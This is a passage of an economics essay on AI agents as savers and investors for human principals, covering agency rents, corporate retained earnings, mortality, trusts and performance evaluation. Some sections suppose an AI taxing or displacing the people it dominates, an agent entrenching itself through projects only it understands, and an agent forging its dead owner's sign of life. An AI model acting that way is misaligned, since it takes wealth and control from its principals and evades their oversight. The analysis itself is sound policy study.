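Competition could eliminate the rent before it compounds. In the bonus example, agents would be willing to pay up to $20 for the job, so a principal with several agents to choose from could recover the whole rent. Wei Dai raised this objection to the review, which originally said that agents would get some rents and now says only that AI agents could. The review's reply was that eliminating all rents takes nearly perfect competition, which is rare. AI systems are easy to copy, which should increase the number of competitors. But copies of one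 model might share the same goals and cooperate, and Hanson lists easy coordination between agents among the factors that make agency problems harder.

The review concluded that existing models can't settle the question. It found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, which rules out the unpleasant surprises that many people fear from AI. Hanson answered that every theory makes assumptions, and that the burden of argument should fall on those who think AI agents will differ radically from other agents.

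These models also mostly assume that courts can enforce contracts. AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, argued that people can't count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents. The review replied that people would soon stop using agents they couldn't hold to a contract. One reader doubted that people would notice so quickly. People might also be unable to stop in a world with Christiano's 100 billion AI employees. Hanson's reassurance is therefore strongest for agents that their principals can still monitor and replace.

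### What a patient AI would leave for people

Even an AI that cared nothing for people and answered to nobody might not take everything from them. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) models an AI so powerful that people can neither punish it nor escape it. If it steals all they have, they will produce less in future. It can instead tax them heavily each year but leave them enough to keep producing.

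Let S be what the AI gets in the first year if it steals, s what it gets in each later year, and T what it gets each year from taxing. With a discount factor of δ, it prefers to tax if

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Suppose people produce 100 units a year. The AI could take all 100 this year and 10 in every later year, or it could tax them 60 units every year. It will choose the tax if its discount factor δ, the value it places today on a unit received next year, is at least about 0.44. Thompson expects an AI to meet such a threshold easily because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan.

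But the AI could set a much higher tax. If people would still work when they kept only 5 of every 100 units, it could take 95, and would prefer this to stealing at any δ above 0.06. Patience stops the AI from destroying production, but nothing in the model gives people a larger share as the AI becomes more patient. Thompson uses the same reasoning to argue that an AI that enslaved people would provide food, healthcare and education if that raised what it could extract from them. The AI would keep whatever remained after its costs, which would include people's income.

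Thompson suggests that a patient AI might choose to commit to a maximum tax so that people would invest more, leaving it more to tax later. This would be a commitment device for the AI, which would choose the limit that earned it the most.

People do better in the model when they have some power. If a government can credibly punish theft, the AI buys what it wants. If several AIs compete and people can move between them, each AI has a reason to take less. Even an AI that deals with people only once may pay them in advance if people refuse to produce more than they need to survive. This threat is hard to carry out, because everyone has to keep refusing while living at subsistence.

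People must also produce something of value to the AI. Thompson argues that they will, even if the AI is better at everything, because it can leave routine work to them and use its own capacity for harder tasks. But people need food, land and energy. If an AI could get 20 units of value a year from the resources that support a worker who produces only 15 for it, it would gain by taking those resources.

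Patience could then leave people worse off. Suppose the AI could spend 300 units on machines to replace its human workers, which would save it 20 units a year starting the following year. With a discount factor of 0.9, those savings are worth 180 units to it today, so it keeps the workers. With a factor of 0.95, they are worth 380, so it builds the machines.

An AI that needed nothing from people would have little reason to steal from them, but might still harm them as a side effect of pursuing its goals. Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop. They would need to have something it wanted and couldn't take.

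## What do corporations show about agents who save for their owners?

A company can outlive its founders, and its managers decide how much of the profit to pay to shareholders and how much to keep. The part they keep, called retained earnings, should make the shares more valuable, but shareholders can't withdraw it. Someone whose AI agent saved for them and controlled when the money came back would be in a similar position.

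### Why owners let companies keep their profits

Paying money out and raising it again is expensive. Fees and a falling share price cost listed American companies 6% to 8% of what they raise from new shares, according to estimates cited in *Existing Methods Provide Unreliable Estimates of the Marginal Value of Cash* (Halford, McConnell and colleagues, 2014). Managers may also need the company's own cash to start a project that they know is good but outsiders doubt.

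Taxes can also favor retaining profits. Suppose a company and its shareholders can both earn 5% a year, and shareholders pay 20% tax on dividends and other investment income. If the company keeps $100 for 20 years and then pays it out with the returns, shareholders get $212 after tax. If it pays the $100 out immediately, they have $80 to invest at 4% after tax and end up with $175.

Retaining profits may even make owners more patient. Malcolm Baker, Stefan Nagel and Jeffrey Wurgler found that American households spend much more of a dollar they receive in dividends than of a dollar their shares gain in value. Many investors apparently spend the income and leave the capital alone, even though they could sell shares to spend more.

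Some owners have become very rich this way. Warren Buffett ran the holding company Berkshire Hathaway for six decades and paid a single dividend, in 1967. From 1965 to 2024 its shares returned almost 20% a year, about twice the American stock market's return. Buffett's test for keeping a dollar was whether it would add at least a dollar to the company's market value.

### Why managers like growth

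Jensen (1986) explained in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* why managers might keep money that fails this test. Growth puts more resources under their control. Their pay tends to rise with sales, and growth creates the new posts that companies need if they reward middle managers with promotions. Paying profits out shrinks what managers control, and may force them to ask investors for money later and answer questions about their plans. Economists use the term empire-building for managers expanding a company for their own benefit beyond the point where it is profitable for the owners.

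Jensen defines free cash flow as the cash left over once a company has funded every project that earns more than its cost of capital, which is the return investors could get elsewhere at similar risk. Suppose a company has $100 million in cash and $40 million worth of good projects, so its free cash flow is $60 million. Shareholders can earn 8% elsewhere, while the best project left earns 4%. If the managers kept the $60 million, they could report growth every year, but after 20 years it would have grown to only $131 million, compared with $280 million in the shareholders' hands.

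Competition usually punishes waste, because a company with high costs loses customers. Jensen pointed out that this pressure is often weakest in the businesses that generate the most free cash flow, such as broadcasters with scarce licenses. These companies rarely need to raise money, so they also avoid investors' questions. The theory therefore predicts the worst waste at profitable companies with few worthwhile investments left.

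### Oil companies with too much money

The price of crude oil rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s. The industry expanded because it expected further increases, but people used less oil, and exploration became more expensive. By the early 1980s the industry had more refineries and reserves than it needed. It was also very profitable. In 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flows of $48.5 billion, or 28% of the total for the 200 companies in a business magazine's survey.

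Jensen thought the oil industry should have shrunk and paid the money out. Instead, it kept exploring, even though its finds were worth an estimated average of 90 cents or less per dollar spent. Oil companies' shares tended to fall when they announced more exploration, whereas other industrial companies' shares tended to rise when they announced new investment. Oil companies also bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought an office-equipment maker. Jensen ranked such purchases among the least successful of the decade and attributed this partly to bad luck.

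### Debt as a commitment device for managers

Jensen preferred debt to a promise of higher dividends, because managers can cut dividends later. If a company borrows and gives the money to its shareholders, it has to pay interest from then on, and lenders can take it to bankruptcy court if it stops. Lenders are unusually reliable enforcers because they want the payments themselves, whereas a provider that locks up a saver's money could gain by releasing it early for a fee.

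In studies that Jensen collected, share prices rose 21.9% over two days when companies gave investors debt in exchange for ordinary shares, and fell 9.9% when they did the reverse. Tax explains part of this, since companies can deduct interest from their profits.

Jensen expected debt to help most at companies with steady cash and few prospects, and less at fast-growing ones that already have to justify themselves to investors. Debt can also constrain a company too much. Jensen noted that few buyouts financed largely with debt had gone bankrupt by then, but he wanted to see how they fared in another recession. Steven Kaplan and Jeremy Stein later found that about a third of the large buyouts from the second half of the 1980s defaulted.

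If managers won't pay out the money, someone else can buy the company, stop the waste and keep part of the gain. Shareholders gained more than $17 billion from three large oil mergers. The threat of a takeover was enough to make Phillips and Unocal buy back shares and cut their spending, while Arco restructured voluntarily. Shareholders in these three companies gained between 20% and 35%.

### What companies did with money from lawsuits

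The oil industry had several problems at once, so its history is a loose test of the theory. A better test needs companies that receive money without gaining anything new to spend it on. *What do firms do with cash windfalls?* (Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer, 1994) examines 11 American companies that had won large lawsuits over past events or products that mattered little to their current business. The typical award was worth 22% of the company's assets after tax and legal fees. Investors valued the typical company at about half of what its assets had cost, a sign that it had few good projects, so its shareholders should have received most of the money.

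| Use of the money | Median, as a share of the award |
|---|---|
| Extra investment in existing operations | 6% |
| Acquisitions of other businesses | 101% |
| Extra dividends | 0% |
| Extra share buybacks | 15% |
| Extra cash pay for the top three executives | 16% |

Most of the companies also borrowed more. DASA, which had made telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a credit-collection business, and sold two of its three new businesses within two years. When the companies bought back shares, they bought mostly from large outside shareholders who could have challenged the managers. Blanchard and colleagues estimate that after three years the median company was worth $31 million less than if it had put its investment money in an account paying 10%.

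Of the eleven companies, the three that made no significant acquisitions all merged with other companies within three years. This suggests a problem with takeovers as a remedy. A company with a lot of cash is an attractive target, so managers who want to keep their jobs may be safer spending the money badly than saving it. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that eleven companies, many of them in trouble, are too few to prove this.

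### Do cash-rich companies make bad purchases?

Jarrad Harford studied 487 acquisitions from 1977 to 1993. Companies with more cash than they seemed to need were more likely to buy other companies, and investors reacted worse to their acquisition announcements. Harford estimated that these buyers lost seven cents of value for every dollar of excess cash they held.

Lie and Liu, in *Corporate Cash Holdings and Acquisitions*, repeated the analysis with 2,785 acquisitions from 1985 to 2015. Investors still reacted worse when the buyer had more cash, but only when it paid at least partly with its own shares. In deals paid entirely in shares, a buyer whose cash was ten percentage points higher as a share of assets had a three-day return about 0.6 points lower. They detected no effect in deals paid entirely in cash, even though those are the deals in which a company spends its cash reserves.

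A company that has cash but pays with shares may be signaling that its managers think the shares are overpriced. Lie and Liu favor this explanation. They found that operating performance improved more after acquisitions by companies with more cash, and found no evidence that cash led companies to make more acquisitions. *Cash-rich Acquirers Do Not Make Bad Acquisitions* also disputes Harford's conclusion.

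Managers may also have less freedom now than in the 1970s. Stulz (2025), in *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, credits Jensen with helping make American corporate governance more efficient. According to *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts*, companies mature enough to distribute cash now account for most of the value and earnings on public stock markets. The evidence from acquisitions is therefore a weaker warning about today's companies than the oil industry was about companies of its time.

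### Shareholders who can insist on dividends

*Agency Problems and Dividend Policies around the World* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues, 2000) tested two explanations of why managers pay dividends. If shareholders force them to, dividends should be higher where the law gives small shareholders more power. If managers pay voluntarily to earn investors' trust, dividends should be higher where the law gives small shareholders less power.

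The working-paper version covers 4,103 companies in 33 countries. In a comparison of the 24 countries with enough data, companies paid out 16.2% of their cash flow in the typical country with strong protection and 9.7% in the typical country with weak protection. This supports the first explanation. The difference between fast-growing and slow-growing companies is also informative:

| Share of cash flow paid as dividends | Fast-growing companies | Slow-growing companies |
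|---|---|---|
| Strong shareholder protection | 14.5% | 18.9% |
| Weak shareholder protection | 10.9% | 8.7% |

Where protection is strong, companies with better prospects keep more of their profits. Shareholders who can demand the money later seem willing to leave it with managers who have a good use for it. Where protection is weak, they seem to take whatever money they can get. (The small difference in the bottom row may be due to chance.) So a right to withdraw money can make owners more willing to let an agent save it, as long as present bias doesn't lead them to use the right too early.

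Later research supports the link but casts doubt on its cause. *Cash dividends and investor protection in Asia* (Goyal and Muckley, 2013) also found that listed companies were more likely to pay dividends in countries with stronger protection. *A Cultural Explanation for the Agency Model of Dividends* (Fidrmuc and Jacob, 2008) compared 6,982 companies in 41 countries and found that culture explained dividends better than the origin of a country's legal system. For example, payouts were higher in more individualistic societies.

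### What a dollar is worth inside a company

Buffett's test suggests a way to measure waste. If shareholders expect managers to waste half of every dollar the company keeps, an extra dollar of cash should raise the company's market value by only about 50 cents.

Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith (2004), in *Corporate Governance and the Value of Cash Holdings*, estimated this value for almost 2,000 American companies between 1990 and 2003. They related each company's yearly share return to the change in its cash, allowing for changes in its profits, debt and other assets. They compared companies whose managers had many defenses against takeovers, or few large shareholders watching them, with companies in the opposite position. In the 2007 version, an extra dollar of cash was worth $0.42 to $0.88 at poorly governed companies, depending on the measure of governance, and $1.27 to $1.62 at well-governed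 ones.

The second pair of figures is implausibly high. A dollar in hand can be worth more than a dollar if it saves a company from raising money, but only up to

1/(1 − c)

where c is the share of the money that raising it would cost. At 8%, the limit is about $1.09. A value of $1.62 would mean that well-governed companies lose 38% of whatever they raise. Halford and colleagues also found that the method values a dollar at $1.07 when companies are adding cash and at $0.15 when they are spending it. They suspect that changes in cash carry other news about a company, which the method mistakes for the value of the cash itself.

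How companies spend their cash is also evidence against weak governance. Dittmar and Mahrt-Smith followed companies with excess cash for five years. Those with many takeover defenses typically used up more than half of it, while those with few kept theirs. Poorly governed companies that spent their excess cash later earned lower returns on their assets. Ammann, Oesch and Schmid (2011) describe similar American evidence that poorly governed companies hold less cash than others but spend large amounts faster. Managers of poorly governed companies therefore keep profits from the owners without saving the money for long.

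### Managers who are too impatient or too comfortable

Critics of stock markets often make the opposite complaint, that managers neglect the future. Jeremy Stein showed in 1989 how this could happen even if investors are perfectly rational. Suppose a manager can add $1 million to this year's profit by skipping maintenance, but doing so will cost the company $1.3 million next year. Investors see the profit but not whether the maintenance was done. They know managers face this temptation, so they assume reported profits are somewhat inflated. A company that did the maintenance would then look worse than it is, so even an honest manager skips it, and companies lose money even though investors aren't fooled.

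John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed about 400 financial executives in the early 2000s. Around 80% said they would cut spending in areas such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet a profit target. More than half said they would delay a new project, even if doing so slightly reduced the company's value. The survey measured what executives said they would do rather than what they did, but it is striking that so many admitted it.

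A company can have both faults. Managers who cut research to meet a target might keep the cash they saved and later spend it on an acquisition. Whether they look patient depends on what their pay and investors reward. An AI provider whose customers choose each year whether to renew could have a similar reason to make its agent favor quick results.

Other managers may prefer a quiet life, as Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan concluded from a study of American states that passed laws protecting companies from takeovers. Managers at the protected companies opened fewer new plants, closed fewer old ones and paid their workers more, while productivity and profits fell. If all managers were empire-builders, these companies should have expanded.

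### An owner who wants the money kept

Retaining profits isn't evidence of an unfaithful agent if the owner asked for it. Mark Zuckerberg, Patel's example of someone who prefers to let wealth compound, controls Meta and would rather have it build more data centers than pay out its profits. He also runs the company, so its manager and its controlling shareholder want the same thing.

Meta's other shareholders own most of the shares, but Zuckerberg can outvote them because his shares carry extra votes. If $10 billion of data centers turned out to be worth only $7 billion, the other shareholders would bear most of the $3 billion loss. They can sell if they disagree with him, though probably at a price already lowered by the same doubts. Meta's accounts alone would not show whether a particular investor wanted the company to be this patient or was helping to fund patience that someone else wanted.

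### Laws against keeping too much

Courts usually let directors decide how much profit to keep. One exception involved Henry Ford, who stopped paying special dividends in 1916 so that the Ford Motor Company could expand and lower its prices. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company, sued. In 1919 Michigan's highest court ordered the company to pay shareholders about $19 million, but let the expansion continue. Directors who can give a business reason for keeping profits rarely lose such cases.

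American tax law also discourages hoarding. The accumulated-earnings tax takes 20% of the profits that a company keeps beyond its reasonable business needs so that its shareholders avoid income tax. Most companies can accumulate $250,000 before having to justify keeping more. The tax is meant to protect government revenue from the kind of deferral that left shareholders with $212 instead of $175 in the earlier example. It is poorly suited to protecting shareholders from managers, because the shareholders' own company pays it. A company can also avoid the tax by showing specific and feasible plans for the cash, which a capable AI agent could draft in minutes.

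Some countries, including Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Greece and Venezuela, have required companies to pay dividends. La Porta and colleagues left these five out of their comparison. Such a rule limits waste without anyone having to judge the managers' plans, but it also takes money from companies that have good uses for it.

### Which checks would work on an AI agent?

A person with their own AI agent has much more reason to monitor it than most shareholders have to monitor a company's managers. Someone who owns $10,000 of a $10 billion company loses only $100 if its managers waste $100 million, so they have little reason to investigate. The sole owner of an account bears the whole loss. Pooling many small accounts could give their owners access to private companies, but each owner would again have little reason to investigate.

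Companies try to align managers with shareholders through pay. In the buyouts Jensen described, top managers often received 15% to 20% of the shares. A principal could pay a provider for good results instead of paying a fee based on the size of the account, which rewards growth in the account much as managers' pay rewards growth in the company. But a bonus would not obviously influence the AI system itself. If the system had goals of its own, it might value the money only as a means of pursuing them. Training can shape those goals more directly than pay shapes a manager's, but the provider does the training.

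Markets would be a weaker check on AI agents than on corporate managers. Shareholders can see what other investors think of a company and can sell to someone more optimistic. A principal whose agent holds listed shares can also see their value, but nobody regularly prices a private project that the agent has started. An agent that reinvests its own returns, as oil companies did in the early 1980s, never has to ask outsiders for money. Hostile takeovers also have no close equivalent, since a rival provider can only offer its services to the principal. If the mandate allows it and the assets can be moved, the principal could accept the offer and dismiss the old agent, which is more than most shareholders can do to a manager.

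The companies that won lawsuits suggest how an agent could make dismissal harder. A successor can easily take over cash, but not half-finished projects that only the current agent understands. A manager might start such projects to stay in charge. An AI agent could end up with them because its plan takes fifty years, and the principal would find the agent just as hard to dismiss.

The law can hold managers personally responsible. Shareholders can sue directors who breach their duties, and courts can ban them from running companies or send them to prison for fraud. An AI agent has no money or liberty of its own to lose, so a principal would have to sue the provider and show that it was responsible for the agent's actions.

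Managers also retire, as even Buffett did at 95. A new chief executive often has good reason to expose a predecessor's failures and close the projects behind them, because the predecessor gets the blame. An AI agent could stay indefinitely, and if the provider replaced it with a newer version trained towards the same goals, the new version might have no reason to change its predecessor's plans.

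## What happens when the agent outlasts the principal?

An AI agent that never retires could keep working after its principal dies. Their different lifespans can bring them into conflict long before then, because the principal can spend what the agent saves only while alive.

### How the risk of death makes people less patient

In 1965 the economist Menahem Yaari worked out how people should save if they don't know when they will die. Someone with no heirs to provide for gets nothing from next year's dollar unless they live to spend it, so their yearly risk of death adds to their discount rate. Olivier Blanchard put this into a model of the whole economy in 1985, assuming for simplicity that the risk is the same at every age.

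Let ρ be the rate at which someone would discount the future if they were certain to live, and μ their yearly risk of death. Their chance of being alive in t years is e^(−μt), so a dollar due then is worth

e^(−ρt) × e^(−μt) = e^(−(ρ+μ)t)

If ρ is 1% and μ is 2%, this person has a 37% chance of living another 50 years and values a dollar due then at about 22 cents. An agent that has the same ρ but does not die would value it at about 61 cents. Neither valuation reflects a mistake or present bias.

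With logarithmic utility, the person would spend 3% of their wealth a year and the agent 1%. So even if people and agents care equally about the future, their spending can differ in the way that eroded the human share of wealth earlier.

In rich countries, the annual risk of death is well below 1% at age 30 and around 5% at 80, so mortality affects older savers' patience much more than younger savers'. Longer lives would narrow the gap in patience between the person and the agent. If medicine cut the risk in the example to 0.5% a year, the person would value the dollar at 47 cents.

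Providers can shut agents down too, but this needn't make an agent less patient. A person who plans to spend their money on themselves values a future dollar less because they may die before they can spend it. But an agent whose goal is a large balance in 2126 can achieve it without still running then.

### What annuities and heirs change

Someone who buys an annuity gives an insurer a lump sum in return for an income for life. In a simple version, the insurer invests the money at 5%. Each year 2% of customers die, and the insurer divides their money among the survivors, who therefore earn about 7%. The risk of death raises customers' discount rate from 1% to 3%, but the extra return cancels this out, so their best plan is to increase spending by 4% a year (7% − 3%). An agent that never dies, with a discount rate of 1% and a return of 5%, would choose the same growth. Yaari showed that people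 without heirs should put all their savings into annuities if insurers offer fair terms.

Annuities don't protect the human share of wealth. Each survivor's wealth grows by 4% a year, but 2% of customers die each year, so the group's total wealth grows by only about 2%. People born later inherit none of it. Few people buy annuities voluntarily, partly because of the cost and partly because they want to keep savings for emergencies or their families.

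Leaving money to heirs can also close the gap. Someone who values a dollar for their children as much as a dollar for themselves can ignore their own death when saving, and will value a dollar in 50 years at 61 cents. If they value their children's dollar half as much as their own, the figure is 41 cents.

Trammell and Patel think people generally care less about what they leave to their heirs than about their own future spending. They cite an estimate that around half of the money people leave behind is left only because they died sooner than they had planned for. A large estate is therefore weak evidence that its owner wanted to be that patient.

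### Funding a life or growing a balance

Suppose a 40-year-old with no heirs gives an agent $1 million and tells it to maximize their wealth in 100 years. Ordinary investments earn 5% a year and the owner can sell them at any time. A long project earns 6% but pays nothing until the end. After a century, the ordinary investments would be worth $132 million and the project $339 million, so the agent chooses the project. The owner gives up everything they could have spent and gets nothing back. (Blanchard's constant risk of 2% would give them a 14% chance of reaching 140, but the real chance is practically zero.)

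The agent has followed its instructions, but the owner gave it the wrong ones. The choice of instruction matters just as much in retirement. Here is what a 65-year-old with $1 million earning 5% could receive over the next 30 years:

| Instruction | Yearly payment | Balance at 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Fund my life until 95 | $65,000 | $0 |
| Live on the returns and keep the capital | $50,000 | $1 million |
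| Maximize the balance at 95 | $0 | $4.3 million |

An agent told to maximize the account balance would treat every withdrawal as a loss. If it were told instead to fund the owner's spending for life, it would treat an empty account when the owner reached 95 as a success, provided the owner had an annuity or pension in case they lived longer.

The difference would widen if the owner learned at 65 that they had five years to live. The money could then pay them about $231,000 a year. An agent funding their life should suggest this immediately, while an agent maximizing a balance would have no reason to change its plan.

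### Who takes over when the owner dies

In American and English law, an agent's authority ordinarily ends when the principal dies. Even a power of attorney that lasts through dementia ends at death. An executor or administrator then takes charge of the estate, pays the debts and passes on the rest. A trading agent with standing instructions might still buy shares after the death if nobody has told the broker, but the executor can close the account. The heirs don't have to continue the dead person's savings plan.

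A trust can outlive the person who set it up, and its terms can prevent anyone from receiving money for decades. If the trustee uses an AI agent to manage the investments, the agent can keep following those terms for beneficiaries who never chose them. Courts and legislatures have disagreed for more than 250 years about who should be able to override such terms.

### Peter Thellusson's will

John M'Culloch, a Scottish landowner, instructed trustees in the 1740s to hold back most of the rents from his estates for 60 years after he and his wife died, and to buy more land for later generations. According to the Scottish Law Commission's *Discussion Paper on Accumulation of Income and Lifetime of Private Trusts* (2010), a court cancelled the arrangement in 1752. The judges objected that M'Culloch's family "might have a great estate, and the heirs in the mean time starve".

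English courts were more willing to enforce this kind of plan. Peter Thellusson, one of England's richest merchant bankers, died in 1797 and left about £600,000 in a trust that was to reinvest all its income in land. The trust would end only after the deaths of all his sons and of any grandsons and grandsons' children born or conceived in his lifetime. The money would then go to the eldest male descendant of each of his three sons. Thellusson left his widow and children smaller sums, but nobody alive when he died could receive any of the trust's money.

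The family sued within nine months. Lord Loughborough, the Lord Chancellor, called the will "so unkind and so illiberal" but upheld it in 1799 because it broke no existing rule. He then put a bill before Parliament to stop others from doing the same. The Accumulations Act 1800 limited how long a trust could add its income to its capital. The person creating the trust had to choose a period such as their own lifetime, 21 years from their death, or the years until certain beneficiaries came of age.

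Another motive, besides sympathy for disappointed families, was the fear that unlimited accumulation would concentrate enough private wealth to threaten the nation's economic independence or the power of the Crown, according to the Ministry of Justice's notes to the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009*. One forecast put Thellusson's fund above £19 million if it earned 5% for 70 years.

The Act didn't apply to Thellusson's own trust, which ran until 1856. By 1859 the estate was worth little more than £500,000. The lawsuits had lasted about 60 years, produced more than 950 court orders and cost about £150,000.

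The forecast of 5% was too high, since the estate initially earned just under £20,000 a year, or about 3.3%. But reinvesting at 3.3% would still have produced about £4 million by 1856. Thellusson had prevented his family from spending the money, but lawyers, administration and poor investments probably accounted for most of the shortfall.

### Beneficiaries who want their money early

Thellusson's heirs couldn't agree to end the trust because nobody would know who they were until the last of the named relatives had died. Richard Wright's great-nephew did get his trust ended early, in *Saunders v. Vautier* (1841), the High Court of Chancery case behind the English rule on doing so. Wright had left him £2,000 of East India stock and told the trustees to reinvest the dividends until he was 25. At 21 he was about to marry and asked for the stock. The will named nobody else to receive it if he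 died before 25, so the court held that it already belonged to him and ordered the trustees to hand it over.

An American court reached the opposite result. Wilbur Claflin left his son Adelbert $10,000 at 21, another $10,000 at 25 and the balance of his share at 30. Adelbert collected the first payment and sued for the rest before he was 25. Nobody else had any claim to the money, but Judge Field, in *Claflin v. Claflin* (1889), refused to release it because the father had been entitled to set the terms. Field added that Adelbert was less likely to spend the money while trustees held it. Even so, Adelbert could sell his right to the later payments, and his creditors could claim it.

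The US Supreme Court later approved the decision. It said that people can't put their own property beyond the reach of creditors while continuing to enjoy it, but can leave property to someone else on those terms. American law therefore lets a dead parent restrain an heir's spending more firmly than living savers can restrain their own, even though savers worried about present bias need the firmer restraint on themselves.

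### What English law allows now

Section 13 of the *Perpetuities and Accumulations Act 2009* abolished the old limits for new private trusts in England and Wales from 6 April 2010, though wills signed before that date remain under the earlier rules. The Act also set a single period of 125 years within which interests under a trust must take effect, which in practice caps how long a trust can accumulate income. A trust set up today could reinvest its income for more than twice as long as Thellusson's did. At 5% a year, £1 million would grow to about £445 million over 125 years.

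Beneficiaries can still end such a trust under the rule from Wright's case if they are all adults, all agree, and are together entitled to everything in it. Charitable trusts have no private owners who could do this, and Parliament kept a limit on how long they can accumulate income, usually 21 years. Some American states, including South Dakota, let private trusts last forever.

The Scottish Law Commission argued in 2010 that the fear of great estates with political power was out of date. It took more seriously the problem of "dead hand" control, in which one generation can remove later generations' freedom to use property as they think best. It suggested letting a court step in when circumstances had materially changed. The fear of great estates would become relevant again if AI agents could make trusts grow as quickly as the forecasters of 1800 expected.

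### Agents that nobody owns

A person could try to avoid trustees and courts by giving an agent its own digital wallet. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) describes agents on a blockchain that keep trading, hiring and copying themselves after their owners die, using infrastructure that nobody can shut down. It proposes rules for inheriting an agent whose owner has died, abandoned it or lost the keys. The rules are fiction, written as a technical standard from 2035, but they address a real problem, since heirs might legally own the agent's money and still be unable to move it without the key.

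Such an agent would survive as long as its investments covered its costs. With $100,000 earning 5% and computing bills of $1,000 a year, it would spend 1% of its wealth annually, the same share as the patient holders in the earlier examples. It could be patient without any preference for the future, because it would no longer have anyone to pay.

An agent can follow instructions for after its owner's death only if something tells it that the owner has died, and a blockchain can't determine that by itself. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026) proposes letting anyone who puts down a deposit file a claim that a person is dead. Official registries, chosen witnesses and the owner's continued silence could support the claim. Others would then have time to challenge it, and stronger evidence would shorten that time. Any authenticated sign of life from the owner would cancel the process. But an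 agent that held its owner's passwords and wrote their messages might be able to produce that sign of life itself.

The same proposal would let an agent finish a dead person's projects and hire other agents to help. So far it is a research prototype in which people draft instructions and talk to a simulation of their agent as it would act after their death. Unlike Thellusson, they can find out which instructions fail while they can still change them.

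Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, consider a more ordinary version of the problem, in which persistent agents operate on public infrastructure with no central authority. Controlling them increasingly depends on shared rules and collective action rather than on the organization that deployed them. An heir who wanted to stop a dead relative's agent there might not know whom to ask. But most personal agents today run on a provider's servers, so the provider could close the account.

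### Why old fortunes dispersed

In the June discussion, *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Patel argued that the great industrialists built their libraries because they were going to die. Trammell called the spending by heirs and foundations that broke up such fortunes "dissipation shocks". Imas accepted that living forever would change much of his own account, which assumes that rich people eventually tire of accumulating wealth.

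An heir's spending can determine whether their children inherit more or less than they did. Someone who earns 5% a year on their wealth and spends 4% of it will have 1.35 times their original fortune after 30 years. If two children share it, each gets about two-thirds of what the parent started with. If an agent held spending to 1%, each child would get about 1.6 times what the parent started with, and each heir's fortune would be larger in every generation despite the division.

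Foundations might also stop dispersing wealth. American foundations must spend 5% of their assets each year, but Trammell and Patel expect returns in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than that, so the rule would have almost no effect. They suggest heavier taxes on large inheritances. Much of what people leave is unplanned, so such a tax would probably discourage saving less than a tax on the wealth or spending of the living would.

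Patel also offered an explanation that doesn't depend on extravagant heirs. Before index funds, it was very hard to own a share of the whole economy. A family that missed the few companies responsible for most of the growth would have fallen behind however little it spent. Patel argued that if the Rockefellers' heirs had been able to match the economy's growth, they would be trillionaires by now.

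Thellusson's trust supports this explanation because it lost value even though no heir could touch it. A modern version might succeed, since an AI agent could both restrain the heirs and invest cheaply in thousands of companies. But Thellusson's trust had to pay out when the last of nine relatives died. In a state that allows perpetual trusts, an agent told only to maximize the balance could make each generation of beneficiaries richer on paper and never pay any of them.

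## Why is it hard to judge and correct an agent with distant goals?

A principal can check immediately whether an agent has put money aside. Finding out whether the agent invested it well can take decades, because any short record depends heavily on luck.

### How long it takes to tell skill from luck

Suppose an agent beats a cheap index fund by an average of a percentage points a year, and its yearly results vary around that average with a standard deviation of n points (the noise). Over T years, its average result will typically miss its true advantage by about n/√T. Statisticians usually want an average at least twice that size before they rule out luck, which takes

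T = (2n/a)²

years. An advantage of 2 points with noise of 6 takes 36 years to detect, and an advantage of 1 point with noise of 5 takes 100. Monthly statements don't shorten the wait. They provide twelve times as many results, but each one is noisier relative to the advantage, and the two effects cancel out.

Actively managed American share funds typically have noise of 6 points, according to an Advisor.ca article by Brad Steiman, who works for the fund company Dimensional. Steiman adds that some managers will pass the test by luck. Among 5,000 managers with no skill, about 125 would be expected to pass. An investor who wanted a second, independent record as confirmation would have to wait 72 years.

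A skilled agent can also fail the test. After 36 years, an agent with a true advantage of 2 points has about an even chance of passing, because its record is as likely to fall short of that advantage as to exceed it. It would need about 73 years to have an 80% chance.

Norway has this problem with its oil fund, which an arm of the central bank manages for the Norwegian people. *Evaluating the Performance of Active Management in Norway's Sovereign Wealth Fund (GPFG)* (Døskeland and Sjuve, 2025) compared the fund's returns from 1998 to 2024 with the benchmark set by the Ministry of Finance. The manager beat the benchmark by 0.27 percentage points a year before management costs, with noise of only 0.63 points. By the formula, about 22 years should have been enough to detect an advantage of that size. Yet after 27 years, a manager with no real advantage would still have had a 20% chance of a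 result at least this far from zero.

The formula assumes that luck in one month is independent of luck in the next. The fund's good and bad months came in clusters, so its 324 months of results contained less information than 324 independent months would have. At this rate, the fund would need about 66 years of results to pass the test.

Døskeland and Sjuve still conclude that active management created about 402 billion kroner of value after costs. The fund did earn that money, but its record isn't enough to show that the manager will do as well again.

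### Plans that pay only at the end

The formula assumes that every year provides some evidence, but a plan that pays nothing until it finishes may provide none before then. Suppose two agents each start a thirty-year project, and only one project will ever be worth anything. If both projects have the same costs and no income for 29 years, a principal who was unsure at first which agent was better has no reason to change their mind before year 30.

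The better agent can even look worse for most of that time. In *Hedge funds, signaling, and optimal lockups*, Linnainmaa and Moreira (2018) model managers who can bet on or against a market crash. If crashes are costly enough, a skilled manager pays a little every year for a position that gains in a crash. An unskilled manager underestimates the danger and bets against a crash.

Suppose a crash happens in 5% of years. The skilled manager loses 1% in an ordinary year and gains 30% in a crash, while the unskilled manager gains 1% and loses 30%. The skilled manager's bet earns 0.55% a year on average, and the unskilled manager's loses as much. But there is a 60% chance of ten years without a crash, in which case the unskilled manager does better every year.

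### Judging early or waiting

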